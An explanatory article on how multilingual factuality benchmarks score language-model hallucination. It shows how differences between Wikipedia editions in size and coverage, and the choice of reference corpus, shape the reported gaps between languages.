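# What factuality benchmarks measure when reference corpora differ across languages

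## How a factuality benchmark turns an answer into a hallucination rate

A factuality benchmark measures how often a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets facts wrong. Language models write fluently even when they lack the facts, and researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. Benchmark designers count them by checking a model's statements against a reference corpus, usually Wikipedia. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its statements that the corpus does not support.

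Models now answer in dozens of languages, and researchers have begun to publish hallucination rates by language. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, tested six models in 19 languages and found more hallucination in languages such as Bengali than in English. A hallucination gap is the difference between one model's rates in two languages. Following a single question through a benchmark helps show what such a gap could mean.

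### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral, once in Spanish and once in Bengali. Marking each answer simply true or false would be too crude, since one error would make a mostly correct answer count as false. Even single sentences are too coarse a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies by the version of ChatGPT then available and found that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed statements that Wikipedia supported with statements that it did not. The paper set out a finer, four-step method, which most of the multilingual work has since adapted.

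First, a program splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The software that Min (2023) released passes each sentence separately to a language model, along with eight worked examples. The sentence "Gabriela Mistral, born in Vicuña in 1889, was a Chilean poet who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1945" yields six claims: she was born in Vicuña, she was born in 1889, she was Chilean, she was a poet, she won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and she won it in 1945.

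The software then splits the Wikipedia article about Mistral into passages of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieves the five that look most relevant to the claim. A judge, also a language model, receives those passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?" If it answers "true", the claim counts as supported. Otherwise the claim counts as unsupported, whether the passages contradict it or just don't mention it, so a true claim can be marked unsupported.

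The last step is averaging. For an answer y that contains n atomic claims, with C as the reference corpus,

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / n

and the support score S of a model M is the average of f over the prompts x that the model answers:

S(M) = E[ f(Mₓ) | M responds to x ]

One minus S is the hallucination rate.

Suppose a Spanish answer and a Bengali answer about Mistral each contain ten claims, and a judge checks each answer against the Wikipedia in its own language. In this hypothetical test, the judge marks nine of the Spanish claims and six of the Bengali ones as supported. The Spanish answer scores 0.9, which gives a hallucination rate of 10 per cent, and the Bengali answer scores 0.6, which gives a rate of 40 per cent. The gap is 30 percentage points.

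A model can do well on this measure by saying very little. "Mistral was a poet" is a single claim and scores a perfect 1.0. Min's software therefore has an optional penalty for short answers. It multiplies f by exp(1 − γ/n) whenever n is no larger than γ, which is 10 by default. At ten claims the factor is exactly 1, so the scores above stand. At eight claims it is 0.78, and at five it is 0.37. Had the Bengali answer made only five claims, all of them supported, it would have scored 0.37, well below the 0.6 it earned with four unsupported claims out of ten. (Chataigner and colleagues print the exponent as (1 − γ)/n, which would cut even a ten-claim answer to 41 per cent of its score. The released code does not do this.)

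According to Min, the penalty would not usually change how models rank against each other. It may change how languages compare, because models write less in some languages than in others. In one run by Chataigner and colleagues, answers averaged 82 claims in English but 34 in the group of languages that includes Bengali and Swahili. Both averages are far above ten, so the penalty can affect only the shortest answers, but anyone comparing scores across languages still needs to know whether it was applied.

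### What the arithmetic leaves in and out

S averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so it doesn't count refusals. In the original test, which covered 183 people, ChatGPT declined 14 per cent of the requests. S also doesn't penalise omissions, so a biography of Mistral loses no points for leaving out the Nobel Prize.

The published scores also count some unchecked claims against the model, though few readers would call these hallucinations. For their first set of scores, Min and colleagues used human annotators, who could label a claim "irrelevant" without verifying it, either because it had nothing to do with the question or because it elaborated on an earlier claim that had already failed. For ChatGPT the shares were 50.0 per cent supported, 27.5 unsupported and 8.3 irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. The published score of 58.3 per cent is 50.0 divided by 85.8, so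 the irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator. They account for nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's apparent hallucination rate.

The score also depends on the judge. Min recommends two automatic judges, one built on ChatGPT and one on a smaller open model with a second test of how well the claim's wording matches the retrieved text. The first gives GPT-4's biographies 73.1 per cent and the second gives them 59.9, but the two judges' scores for different models have a correlation of 0.99. These models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still better at ranking models than at measuring how often any of them is wrong. A ranking of languages is less protected from differences in scoring. Two models tested in English are scored by the same judge against the same encyclopedia, whereas the Spanish and Bengali answers about Mistral may be checked against different encyclopedias, and the judge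 may be more accurate in one language than the other.

The definition makes three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also makes. The first is that whether the reference supports a claim is beyond debate. The second is that every claim matters equally, so a wrong birth year counts as much as an invented crime. The third is that the pieces of information in the reference neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and English Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well, which was a fair choice for one language and one encyclopedia.

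### Many Wikipedias

Wikipedia began in English in January 2001, and German, Catalan, French and other editions followed within months. As of December 2026, there are 348 active language editions. Each edition is built separately by volunteers who write in its language, and they decide which subjects deserve an article and what goes into it. An editor may translate an article from another edition, but either version can then change without the other.

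Chataigner and colleagues tried to measure how far the editions diverge. They took the Wikipedia summaries of 485 well-known people in all 19 languages, translated them into English and scored them against English Wikipedia, as if a model had written them. The English summaries, scored against themselves, mostly landed between 90 and 100 per cent, so several points of any shortfall are noise from the checker. The other editions scored much lower, but this does not mean they are less accurate, because a true detail missing from the English article lowers a Polish article's score as much as a mistake does.

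The editions also differ greatly in size. The table lists each edition's current article count, along with the language's number of speakers and its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that model developers use as training text. Chataigner and colleagues compiled the last two figures in 2024.

| Language | Wikipedia articles (December 2026) | Active Wikipedia users | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
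|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 1,456 | 46.45% |
| Spanish | 2,154,378 | 36,152 | 559 | 4.55% |
| Arabic | 1,341,731 | 5,443 | 274 | 0.59% |
| Bengali | 193,830 | 1,748 | 273 | 0.10% |
| Swahili | 140,354 | 220 | 72 | 0.008% |

Bengali and Swahili are low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text available for training and checking models. The term has nothing to do with how many people speak them. Bengali has about half as many speakers as Spanish, but one eleventh of the Wikipedia articles and roughly one forty-fifth of the web text. (Article counts are a rough guide at best, since they do not show how long the articles are or whom they cover.)

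Gaps in hallucination rate between languages are hard to interpret because the model and the reference corpus are likely to be weak in the same languages. A model trained on little Bengali text may well be less accurate in Bengali, but a language with little text online also tends to have a thin Wikipedia.

### Three ways beyond English

Anyone who wants to score the Bengali answer about Mistral has to pick a reference, and researchers have tried three.

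One option is the native reference, the edition in the language of the answer. It needs no translation, and local editors may have written about people who are missing from the English edition. However, the reference then changes with the language. The Spanish answer is checked against an encyclopedia of two million articles, and the Bengali answer against one of fewer than two hundred thousand.

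Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Multi-FAct* by translating answers in all nine of their languages into English and checking them against English Wikipedia. They chose a single reference because Wikipedia editions differ in size and scope, which makes scores hard to compare, and because key parts of the FActScore software work only in English. To test whether translation distorts the facts, they took English biographies that human annotators had already scored, had GPT-4 translate them into the eight other languages, and ran the whole pipeline on the results. The average error stayed within about four percentage points of the human score in every language, including Bengali and Swahili. This is reassuring about translation but somewhat less so about real use, because clean machine translations of English text are probably easier to translate back than text a model writes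 directly in Swahili. A harder limit is that English Wikipedia has no article on some subjects, including many local politicians.

The third option is to check claims against the web. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), Google's Gemini Pro wrote search queries for each claim, read the results and decided whether the claim held up. The web contains far more information than any one encyclopedia, but also more mistakes. For Arabic biographies that Gemini Pro had itself written, switching from Wikipedia to search results raised the share of claims that the judge wrongly passed from 4.4 to 11.5 per cent, measured against the verdicts of native speakers who could use the whole internet.

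The choice of reference matters a good deal. Chataigner and colleagues scored the same answers against the native-language edition of Wikipedia and, after translation, against the English edition. For a group of well-resourced languages (Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French and Polish), the average score was 58.5 per cent by the first method and 69.3 by the second. English itself scored 70.3 and 71.8, so the gap between English and these languages shrank from almost twelve points to less than three. The judge's working language also differed, as it worked in the other language under the first method and in English under the second. For the low-resource group, the gap hardly moved, from about 26 points against the native editions to 24 against the English one.

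### When the reference also writes the question

Many factuality tests use only questions with short answers, such as "In which year did Gabriela Mistral win the Nobel Prize in Literature?", and check each reply against an answer key. This takes less work than grading long answers and leaves less room for dispute. A translated question set can also use the same key in every language.

When a model writes a biography, it decides what to say, and the reference has to cover whatever it claims. When test designers draw a short-answer set from an encyclopedia or a database, the reference supplies both the questions and the answers. A true reply can hardly be marked wrong because the reference lacks the fact, since nobody writes a question without an answer to put in the key. Gaps in the reference instead determine which questions the test leaves out, and the score doesn't reflect those omissions.

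Short questions also miss some of the errors that occur in longer writing. Min and colleagues found that all three systems they tested became less accurate as a biography went on. They suggest this is likely because the opening lines tend to contain facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. Long-form checking is messy, but it is worth doing because people who use chatbots mostly read whole answers.

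The Spanish answer about Mistral scored 0.9 and the Bengali answer scored 0.6. The model may have made three more false statements in Bengali. Or perhaps it made the same ten statements in both languages, and the Bengali article leaves out three of the true ones. The software may also have made mistakes in splitting the Bengali answer into claims, retrieving evidence for them or judging them. Each of these would produce the same 0.6, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the model hallucinated more in Bengali.

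## Supported, unsupported and false: what the score measures

The judge in the Mistral example marked four of the ten Bengali claims as unsupported. Those four claims may still be true, because support depends on the reference corpus rather than on the facts. The reference supports a claim if a reader could infer the claim from it, and contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, the reference does not settle whether the claim is true.

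Suppose a Bengali article correctly gives the year of Gabriela Mistral's Nobel Prize as 1945, misprints her birth year as 1898 instead of 1889, and omits her career in schools. A model's claims about her could then fall into any of six groups.

| What the imagined article does | True claim | False claim | Benchmark's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | She won the Nobel Prize in 1945 | She was born in 1898 | Supported |
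| Contradicts the claim | She was born in 1889 | She won the Nobel Prize in 1954 | Unsupported |
| Does not mention the matter | She ran a girls' school in Temuco | She trained as a doctor | Unsupported |

An answer containing all six claims would score 2 out of 6, although three of the claims are true. The benchmark would count four claims as hallucinations, two of which are true, and would not flag the wrong birth year.

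### When absence counts as falsehood

"Contradicted" and "not mentioned" end up under one label because the judge can answer only true or false. Database theorists call the rule behind this the closed-world assumption: whatever the database does not contain is false. A survey of the subject, *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), writes it as

⟨s, p, o⟩ ∉ K ⇒ ⟨s, p, o⟩ ∉ Kⁱ

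Here ⟨s, p, o⟩ is a statement with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Mistral, won, Nobel Prize". K is the database as it exists, and Kⁱ is an ideal version that contains every true statement. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, and we cannot tell which from the database alone.

The closed-world rule suits a company's staff register, since anyone missing from it presumably doesn't work there. It suits an encyclopedia article less well, because editors choose what to include. The survey also describes mixed rules that treat some parts of a database as complete and leave the rest open. Careful readers of Wikipedia do much the same. They assume that someone missing from the list of Nobel laureates in literature almost certainly never won, but they don't expect an article to list every job its subject held.

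Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. Fewer than half of them (13) contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. The researchers classed another seven as contradicted by the page as a whole, often because they thought Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her article nor the film's mentions the other, which is decent evidence that she didn't, since articles about films usually list the cast. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, but the lack of a mention proves very little in his case. The other ten were mostly subjective statements or annotators' mistakes.

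Some unsupported claims are simply true. ChatGPT correctly stated that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about female genital mutilation, but Wikipedia did not mention the book, so the claim counted against the model. (It was one of three true claims in a sample of 30 unsupported ones about little-known people.)

The multilingual work has the same ambiguity. Chataigner and colleagues' hallucination rates include both claims that contradict Wikipedia and claims that it merely omits, in an unknown proportion, although their list of limitations says the metric can verify only hallucinations that directly contradict the reference. They suggest that future work should deal with unverifiable claims separately, which would help most in languages whose Wikipedias cover little.

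*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do that. The benchmark's designer first states what counts as the reference, then labels each claim true, false or unknown relative to it. Only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination. Under this scheme, the girls' school and the medical training would both be labelled unknown, which is the only label the imagined article can justify.

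*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the labelling rule changes the results. Three small models answered the same 300 English questions. A human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the short reference answer or contained a specific false claim. Automatic judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One instruction told them to judge each answer by whether the reference supported it, and another told them that missing information is not in itself a hallucination.

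For the 300 answers by Google's Gemma-2-9B, the annotator found 114 hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 238 when judging support and 113 when judging factual correctness. The count from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 134 to 107, so the results depend heavily on how each judge interprets its instructions. In a follow-up test, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers before judging them for support. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent, which suggests that true additions were the main cause of these errors.

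These reference answers were very short, so almost any elaboration went beyond them. The distortion should be smaller with a full Wikipedia article, which contains far more, but it should grow as articles get shorter. This is a problem when a benchmark compares a Wikipedia edition with long articles to one with short articles.

### Agreement with a passage and agreement with the world

For some tasks, support from a given text is the right test. A summary of a company's earnings report, for example, should contain only what is in the report. Researchers call agreement with a supplied passage faithfulness, and agreement with the world factuality. Liu and colleagues give an example of a reply that is factual but unfaithful. A user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has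 no real address.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, measure faithfulness across languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, starts from an existing collection of Wikipedia passages in 306 languages, each with a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. For 215 of those languages, they had GPT-5-mini turn the correct answers into plausible wrong ones by altering facts, dates or numbers, usually subtly. The program recorded which words it had changed. They used the correct and altered answers to train a small classifier for each of 30 European languages. Each classifier marks every token of an answer as supported or unsupported.

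They then gave five models 1,000 passages and questions in each of four languages. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the classifier flagged at least one token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

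Every model did worst in Icelandic and best in English. Answers missing from a thin Icelandic Wikipedia can't explain the gap, because each passage contained the answer. The gap is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models than a gap in biography scores would be.

It isn't conclusive, though, because the checker also changes with the language. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifiers may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. They also note that models' vocabularies split Icelandic words into more tokens, which can inflate the token-level rate. More tokens also mean more chances for a false alarm somewhere in an answer. The Danish results are harder to attribute to the checker. On the artificial errors, the Danish and German classifiers had almost the same accuracy, just under 90 per cent, yet all five models had higher rates in Danish than in German. Real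 errors may differ from the ones GPT-5-mini invented, however.

Biography benchmarks measure a model's faithfulness to a document it wasn't given, and researchers report the result as factuality. *OpenFActScore* describes the knowledge source as documents that a generated text needs to abide by. That would be a good description of the report a model is asked to summarize, but a model writing about Mistral from memory never receives her Wikipedia article.

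*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, only for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's own training data. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it answers that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it is now wrong but, by this definition, not hallucinating. The definition is useful for diagnosing models, but applying it strictly would require knowing what the training data contained. The rest of the comparison between languages concerns whether the model's statements are true.

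### The score as an equation

The support score depends on three rates. The true-claim rate p is the share of a model's claims that are true. The recognition rate c is the share of true claims that the checker judges to be supported by the reference. The false-support rate e is the share of false claims that the checker judges to be supported.

Suppose a model makes N claims. Then pN of them are true, and the benchmark accepts pcN of these. The other (1 − p)N are false, and it accepts (1 − p)eN of those. Adding the accepted claims and dividing by N gives the support score:

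S = pc + (1 − p)e

In words, the score is the share of claims that are true and recognised, plus the share that are false and accepted anyway. (Benchmarks usually average over answers. The equation still holds if p, c and e give every answer the same total weight, however many claims it contains.)

The following numbers are invented, but they show what the equation allows.

| | p | c | e | Support score S | Reported hallucination rate | Claims actually false |
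|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.860 | 14.0% | 10% |
| Language B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 45.5% | 10% |
| Language C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.860 | 14.0% | 20% |

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims in each of two languages, A and B, and 900 are true in each language. In A, the benchmark marks 855 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones as supported, for a total of 860. In B, it marks only 540 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones as supported, for a total of 545. The measured hallucination rate is therefore 31.5 percentage points higher in B, even though the model makes 100 false claims in both languages.

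Language C has the opposite problem. The model makes twice as many false claims as in A, but the benchmark accepts half of them. It accepts 760 true claims and 100 false ones, so the score is again 0.86. Anyone comparing A with C would see no gap and miss a real model failure.

*HalluHard* (2026) describes both kinds of error in a widely used checker that looks up claims with a search engine. The checker may reject a true claim because the search didn't return the relevant passage, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. A judge's own associations can also cause errors. Min and colleagues found that one judge accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although the reference calls him Canadian, and they attribute this to an association between names and nationalities. The reference itself can be wrong too. If a model has learned an error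 from the Bengali Wikipedia and a benchmark checks its answer against the same edition, the error will usually pass.

In the equation, when p is 0.9, a change in c moves the score nine times as much as an equal change in e, because the model makes nine times as many true claims as false ones. So the more accurate models become, the more their reported hallucination rates depend on recognition. If a model made no false claims, S would equal c. In language B, that model would score 0.60, and the benchmark would report a hallucination rate of 40 per cent.

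Real improvements can also look smaller in some languages than in others. If c and e stay fixed, raising p by ten points raises the score by ten times (c − e) points. That comes to 9 points in A, 5.5 in B and 4.5 in C. If c and e were equal, the score would contain no information about truth.

c and e depend on the claims a model makes, so they are not constants of a language. A model that gives only nationalities and professions will have more of its true claims recognised than one that describes someone's years as a village teacher. Calculating p from S therefore requires separate estimates of c and e for the answers being scored.

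### Human authors under the same rule

Encyclopedia articles written by people are a good test of the benchmark because most of their claims should be true in any language. The benchmark does badly on this test. Chataigner and colleagues found that, when scored against English Wikipedia, summaries from the other 18 editions score far below the English ones. The benchmark therefore counts claims that volunteers wrote in the Polish and Tamil summaries as hallucinations.

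The 485 people each had articles in all 19 languages, and Americans and English speakers were heavily overrepresented, so English Wikipedia probably covers the group about as well as it covers anyone. Even so, the summaries in other languages contained a good deal that the pipeline could not match to the English text.

Min and colleagues scored human-written English biographies against English Wikipedia and found them substantially more factual than those of all 12 models. But the human-written biographies came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and human writers look much more reliable when the reference contains their own text.

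If p is close to 1 for the human summaries, S is close to c, and the shortfall is mostly true material that the English articles lack or the checker fails to recognise. Some of the shortfall must be mistakes by editors or by GPT-4o-mini, which did the translating. The published scores don't separate the mistakes from the true material. Chataigner and colleagues still cite them when they suggest that the quality of the native editions may explain why models score lower against those editions, but the comparison can't establish that.

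The human summaries would still make a useful baseline. If a model writing in Polish scores about as low against English Wikipedia as the Polish editors do, the low score alone is weak evidence that the model is unreliable. A model could outscore the editors by translating the English article, which would make its answers closer to the reference but not necessarily more accurate.

### The case for measuring support

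Min and colleagues deliberately chose to measure support rather than truth, arguing that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a knowledge source that users consider trustworthy. This makes practical sense because readers can't compare a claim with the world directly and have to look it up somewhere. A true claim that nobody can check is of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

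In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built a system that attached a quotation from a web page to each answer. Human raters then judged whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Without such evidence, they argue, users must either accept a model's claims blindly or verify them on their own. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, once worded as "verifiability, not truth", similarly allows editors to add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are sure that something is true.

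However, the same policy undermines the closed-world reading of Wikipedia. Under it, editors need not include everything verifiable and may not cite Wikipedia articles in any language as sources. Wardere's memoir is easy to verify because Google Books lists it, but Wikipedia didn't mention it. Support from Wikipedia is a much narrower standard than verifiability, so the argument for verifiability justifies a broad reference better than any single edition.

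Support does not guarantee truth either. Menick and colleagues tested their system on questions that invite common misconceptions and found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by testing only whether a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the model's statement. They do not judge whether s is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

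On this view, one minus S is the share of claims that a particular source doesn't support, so calling it a hallucination rate is misleading. The choice of source also determines what the score measures. Checking a Bengali answer against the Bengali Wikipedia estimates how much of it a reader could confirm there in Bengali. Checking it against the English edition estimates how much a reader of English could confirm, and neither estimate is correct for all purposes.

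On this view, the gap between languages A and B is a real disadvantage for readers of B, who can confirm far fewer of the true things a model tells them. But better reference articles would narrow the gap more than a more truthful model would. A developer could also raise a model's score in B by making it leave out true statements that the reference lacks. Readers would then get less information, and a larger share of it would be false.

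## Coverage: true statements that the reference does not contain

In the invented comparison of languages A and B, the benchmark recognised far fewer of the model's true claims in B. One likely cause of such a difference is coverage, the share of true claims that the reference contains. A true claim may be missing because the reference has no article on the subject or because its article leaves out the fact.

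Both levels affect the recognition rate c. Let a be the share of a model's true claims that concern subjects with an article, d the share of those claims that the article supports, and r the share of supported claims that the checker recognises. Then, leaving aside true claims that the checker accepts without evidence,

c = a × d × r

If a is 0.9, d is 0.7 and r is 0.95, then c is about 0.60, the value in language B. Biography benchmarks usually ask only about people who have an article in the reference, which sets a to 1. Missing articles then no longer affect the score, but missing facts still do.

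### How many subjects the editions share

In *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, Hecht and Gergle (2010) tested the assumption that English Wikipedia contains everything in the smaller editions and more. They used 25 of the largest editions as they stood in mid-2009. Wikipedia articles link to articles on the same subject in other languages, and they treated every set of articles joined by such links, directly or through a third language, as one concept. A Korean article and a Slovak one therefore count as the same concept if both link to the same English article.

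Over 74 per cent of the concepts appeared in only one of the 25 Wikipedia editions, and 0.12 per cent (6,966 concepts) appeared in all of them. The English edition was more than three times the size of the German edition but covered only 51 per cent of the concepts in the German one. The Prinzipalmarkt, a major shopping district in Münster, had an article only in German, while the American country duo Big and Rich had one only in English.

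Missing links would make the editions look more separate than they are, so bilingual coders searched by hand for counterparts that the method had overlooked. They estimated the chance of a missing link at 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the language pair. Even if the rate were 8 per cent for every pair, and every missing link belonged to a concept that seemed to exist in only one language, 68 per cent of concepts would still appear in a single edition.

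Ten years later the overlap had barely changed. *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020) counted 18 million topics across all editions, of which English covered 31 per cent. The English edition had six million articles and the German one 2.4 million, but they shared only 1.2 million topics. Half of the German topics still had no English article, although both editions had at least roughly doubled in size. The ten most active editions had 100,000 topics in common.

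These counts give an obscure river the same weight as the theory of evolution, and most of the unshared subjects are obscure. Coverage looks much better for a short list of general concepts. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) looked up 150 concepts in 20 languages, including Hindi and Swahili, and found articles for all but 154 of the 3,000 combinations. Of those articles, 47 were too short to use.

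Coverage drops quickly and unevenly for less famous subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) built a factuality test about rivers, natural disasters and car models. They started from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and counted how many of its entries had usable articles in English and Chinese. Wikipedia's editors mark articles that are too short and incomplete as stubs.

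| | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in Wikidata | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English article | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With an English article that is not a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |
| With a Chinese article | 11,204 | 1,135 | 848 |
| With a Chinese article that is not a stub | 2,984 | 1,069 | 809 |

The Chinese edition has nearly a third as many articles on disasters as the English one, but less than an eighth as many on car models. How well an edition covers the world depends on what people ask about, so no single figure can describe it. Counting articles would also make the Chinese edition look far more useful than it is, because nearly three quarters of its river articles are stubs.

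The newest figures on people concern names rather than articles. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that 68.2 per cent of the people it examined had a German label, 54.1 per cent a Spanish one and 5.1 per cent a Swahili one. A label only records what someone is called in a language, so it is weak evidence that an article about them exists.

### How much the articles contain

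Two editions can share a subject and still tell readers quite different things about it. Hecht and Gergle measured this by comparing the links that each article makes to other subjects in its own edition. If L₁ and L₂ are the sets of subjects to which two articles link, the overlap is

OC = |L₁ ∩ L₂| / min(|L₁|, |L₂|)

Dividing by the smaller set means that a short article does not lower the score if the longer one has the same links. Even so, the average score over 217,000 pairs of articles was only 0.41. For instance, the Spanish article on psychology had a section on Latin America's contribution to the field, with links that the German article lacked.

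Counting links only roughly measures which facts an article contains. Both of those articles discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it, so some of the apparent difference comes from linking habits. But Hecht and Gergle drew this sample from the few thousand concepts that all 25 editions cover, such as "Milk" and "Periodic Table", and overlap may well be lower for subjects that fewer editors care about.

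San Francisco shows both levels of coverage. According to *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia*, 165 of the 292 editions then in existence had an article on the city, and 86 named its mayor. Only 24 of those named the current mayor, but an outdated name is an error rather than an omission. A shortage of editors probably explains much of the missing coverage, since more than half of the editions had fewer than ten active contributors.

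Wikipedia articles are also longer on average in English than in other languages. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia text in 50 languages, contains about 23 sentences per English article and about 12 per article in the other 49 languages. Its count of English articles is higher than Wikipedia's own, so these averages are approximate.

English Wikipedia is also incomplete. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) draws questions on 599 topics from articles in 49 other languages and excludes every claim that English Wikipedia already contained. The remaining questions concern claims that English Wikipedia lacks or contradicts. A benchmark that used English Wikipedia as its reference would give a score of zero to a model that answered all of these questions exactly as the other editions do.

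### What short articles do to a score

Shafayat and colleagues tested how well other editions could replace the English one as the reference. They used the human-scored English biographies of 157 people from Min's original study. For each person, they took the article from another edition, translated it into English with GPT-3.5 and reran the automatic scoring with the translation as the reference. The error is the difference between the new score and the human score.

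The error was close to zero with the English article, larger with the French, Spanish and German articles, and largest with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It also grew roughly linearly as articles got shorter. The judge worked in English throughout, so weakness in Bengali or Korean can't explain the pattern, although the translation may have lost some information.

The human annotators originally checked these biographies against English Wikipedia, so if an Arabic article confirms a true claim that the English article omits, the experiment counts the Arabic-based verdict as an error. The experiment shows how quickly verdicts diverge from the English-based ones as the reference article gets shorter, which does not necessarily mean that they become less accurate.

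Shafayat and colleagues then sampled biographies from each edition and kept the 100 longest that had an English counterpart. The table gives average lengths in words, after translation into English. Each row compares articles about the same 100 people, but the people differ between rows.

| Edition | Length in that edition | Length in English Wikipedia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 | 61% |
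| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 | 58% |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 | 50% |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 | 49% |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 | 48% |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 | 30% |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 | 17% |

The Swahili figure is surprisingly low, since these are among the longest biographies in that edition. Bengali Wikipedia is far smaller than the Spanish edition, but its longest biographies are almost as long relative to their English counterparts. A benchmark limited to these people would show little difference in length between the Bengali and Spanish editions, and perhaps little difference in coverage, but one with less famous people might show a large difference.

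In their main experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of each country's 2015 leader in nine languages and scored them all against English Wikipedia. Swahili scored 61.9 per cent and English 61.5, followed by Bengali at 58.2, Arabic at 51.5, and Korean and Chinese both at 48.7. This order does not follow the size of the Wikipedia editions or the amount of text online in each language.

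Coverage can differ across languages even when the reference is the same. GPT-4 stated far more facts in English than in Bengali, and any article may more easily support a brief answer. A Chinese answer may also contain true details that only Chinese sources report. The low Chinese score could come from false statements, true statements missing from English Wikipedia, or both.

### The same claims checked against Wikipedia and the internet

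Separating these possibilities requires checking the same claims against more than one reference, preferably with human judges. Kim and colleagues did this in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, which they chose to represent high, medium and low levels of digital resources. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote the biographies, and GPT-4 split them into claims. Two native speakers of each language judged the claims and agreed well, with kappa scores (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) between 73 and 80 out of 100.

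To compare references, Kim and colleagues selected 32 biographies in each language, divided among people who were locally popular, locally unpopular, internationally popular and internationally unpopular. "Local" meant Spain and South America for Spanish, the Arab world for Arabic and the Indian subcontinent for Bengali. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Annotators labelled the claims three times, using the person's article in the native-language Wikipedia, then English Wikipedia, and then anything they could find on the internet. Kim and colleagues treated the internet labels as correct because the internet includes both Wikipedia editions and many other sources.

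The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of claims that the annotators accepted, and the third gives the percentage on which the Wikipedia and internet labels agreed.

| Model and language | Native Wikipedia | Internet | Agreement | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2 | 97.5 | 62.7 | 0.62 |
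| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3 | 82.9 | 91.9 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8 | 82.0 | 74.1 | 0.69 |

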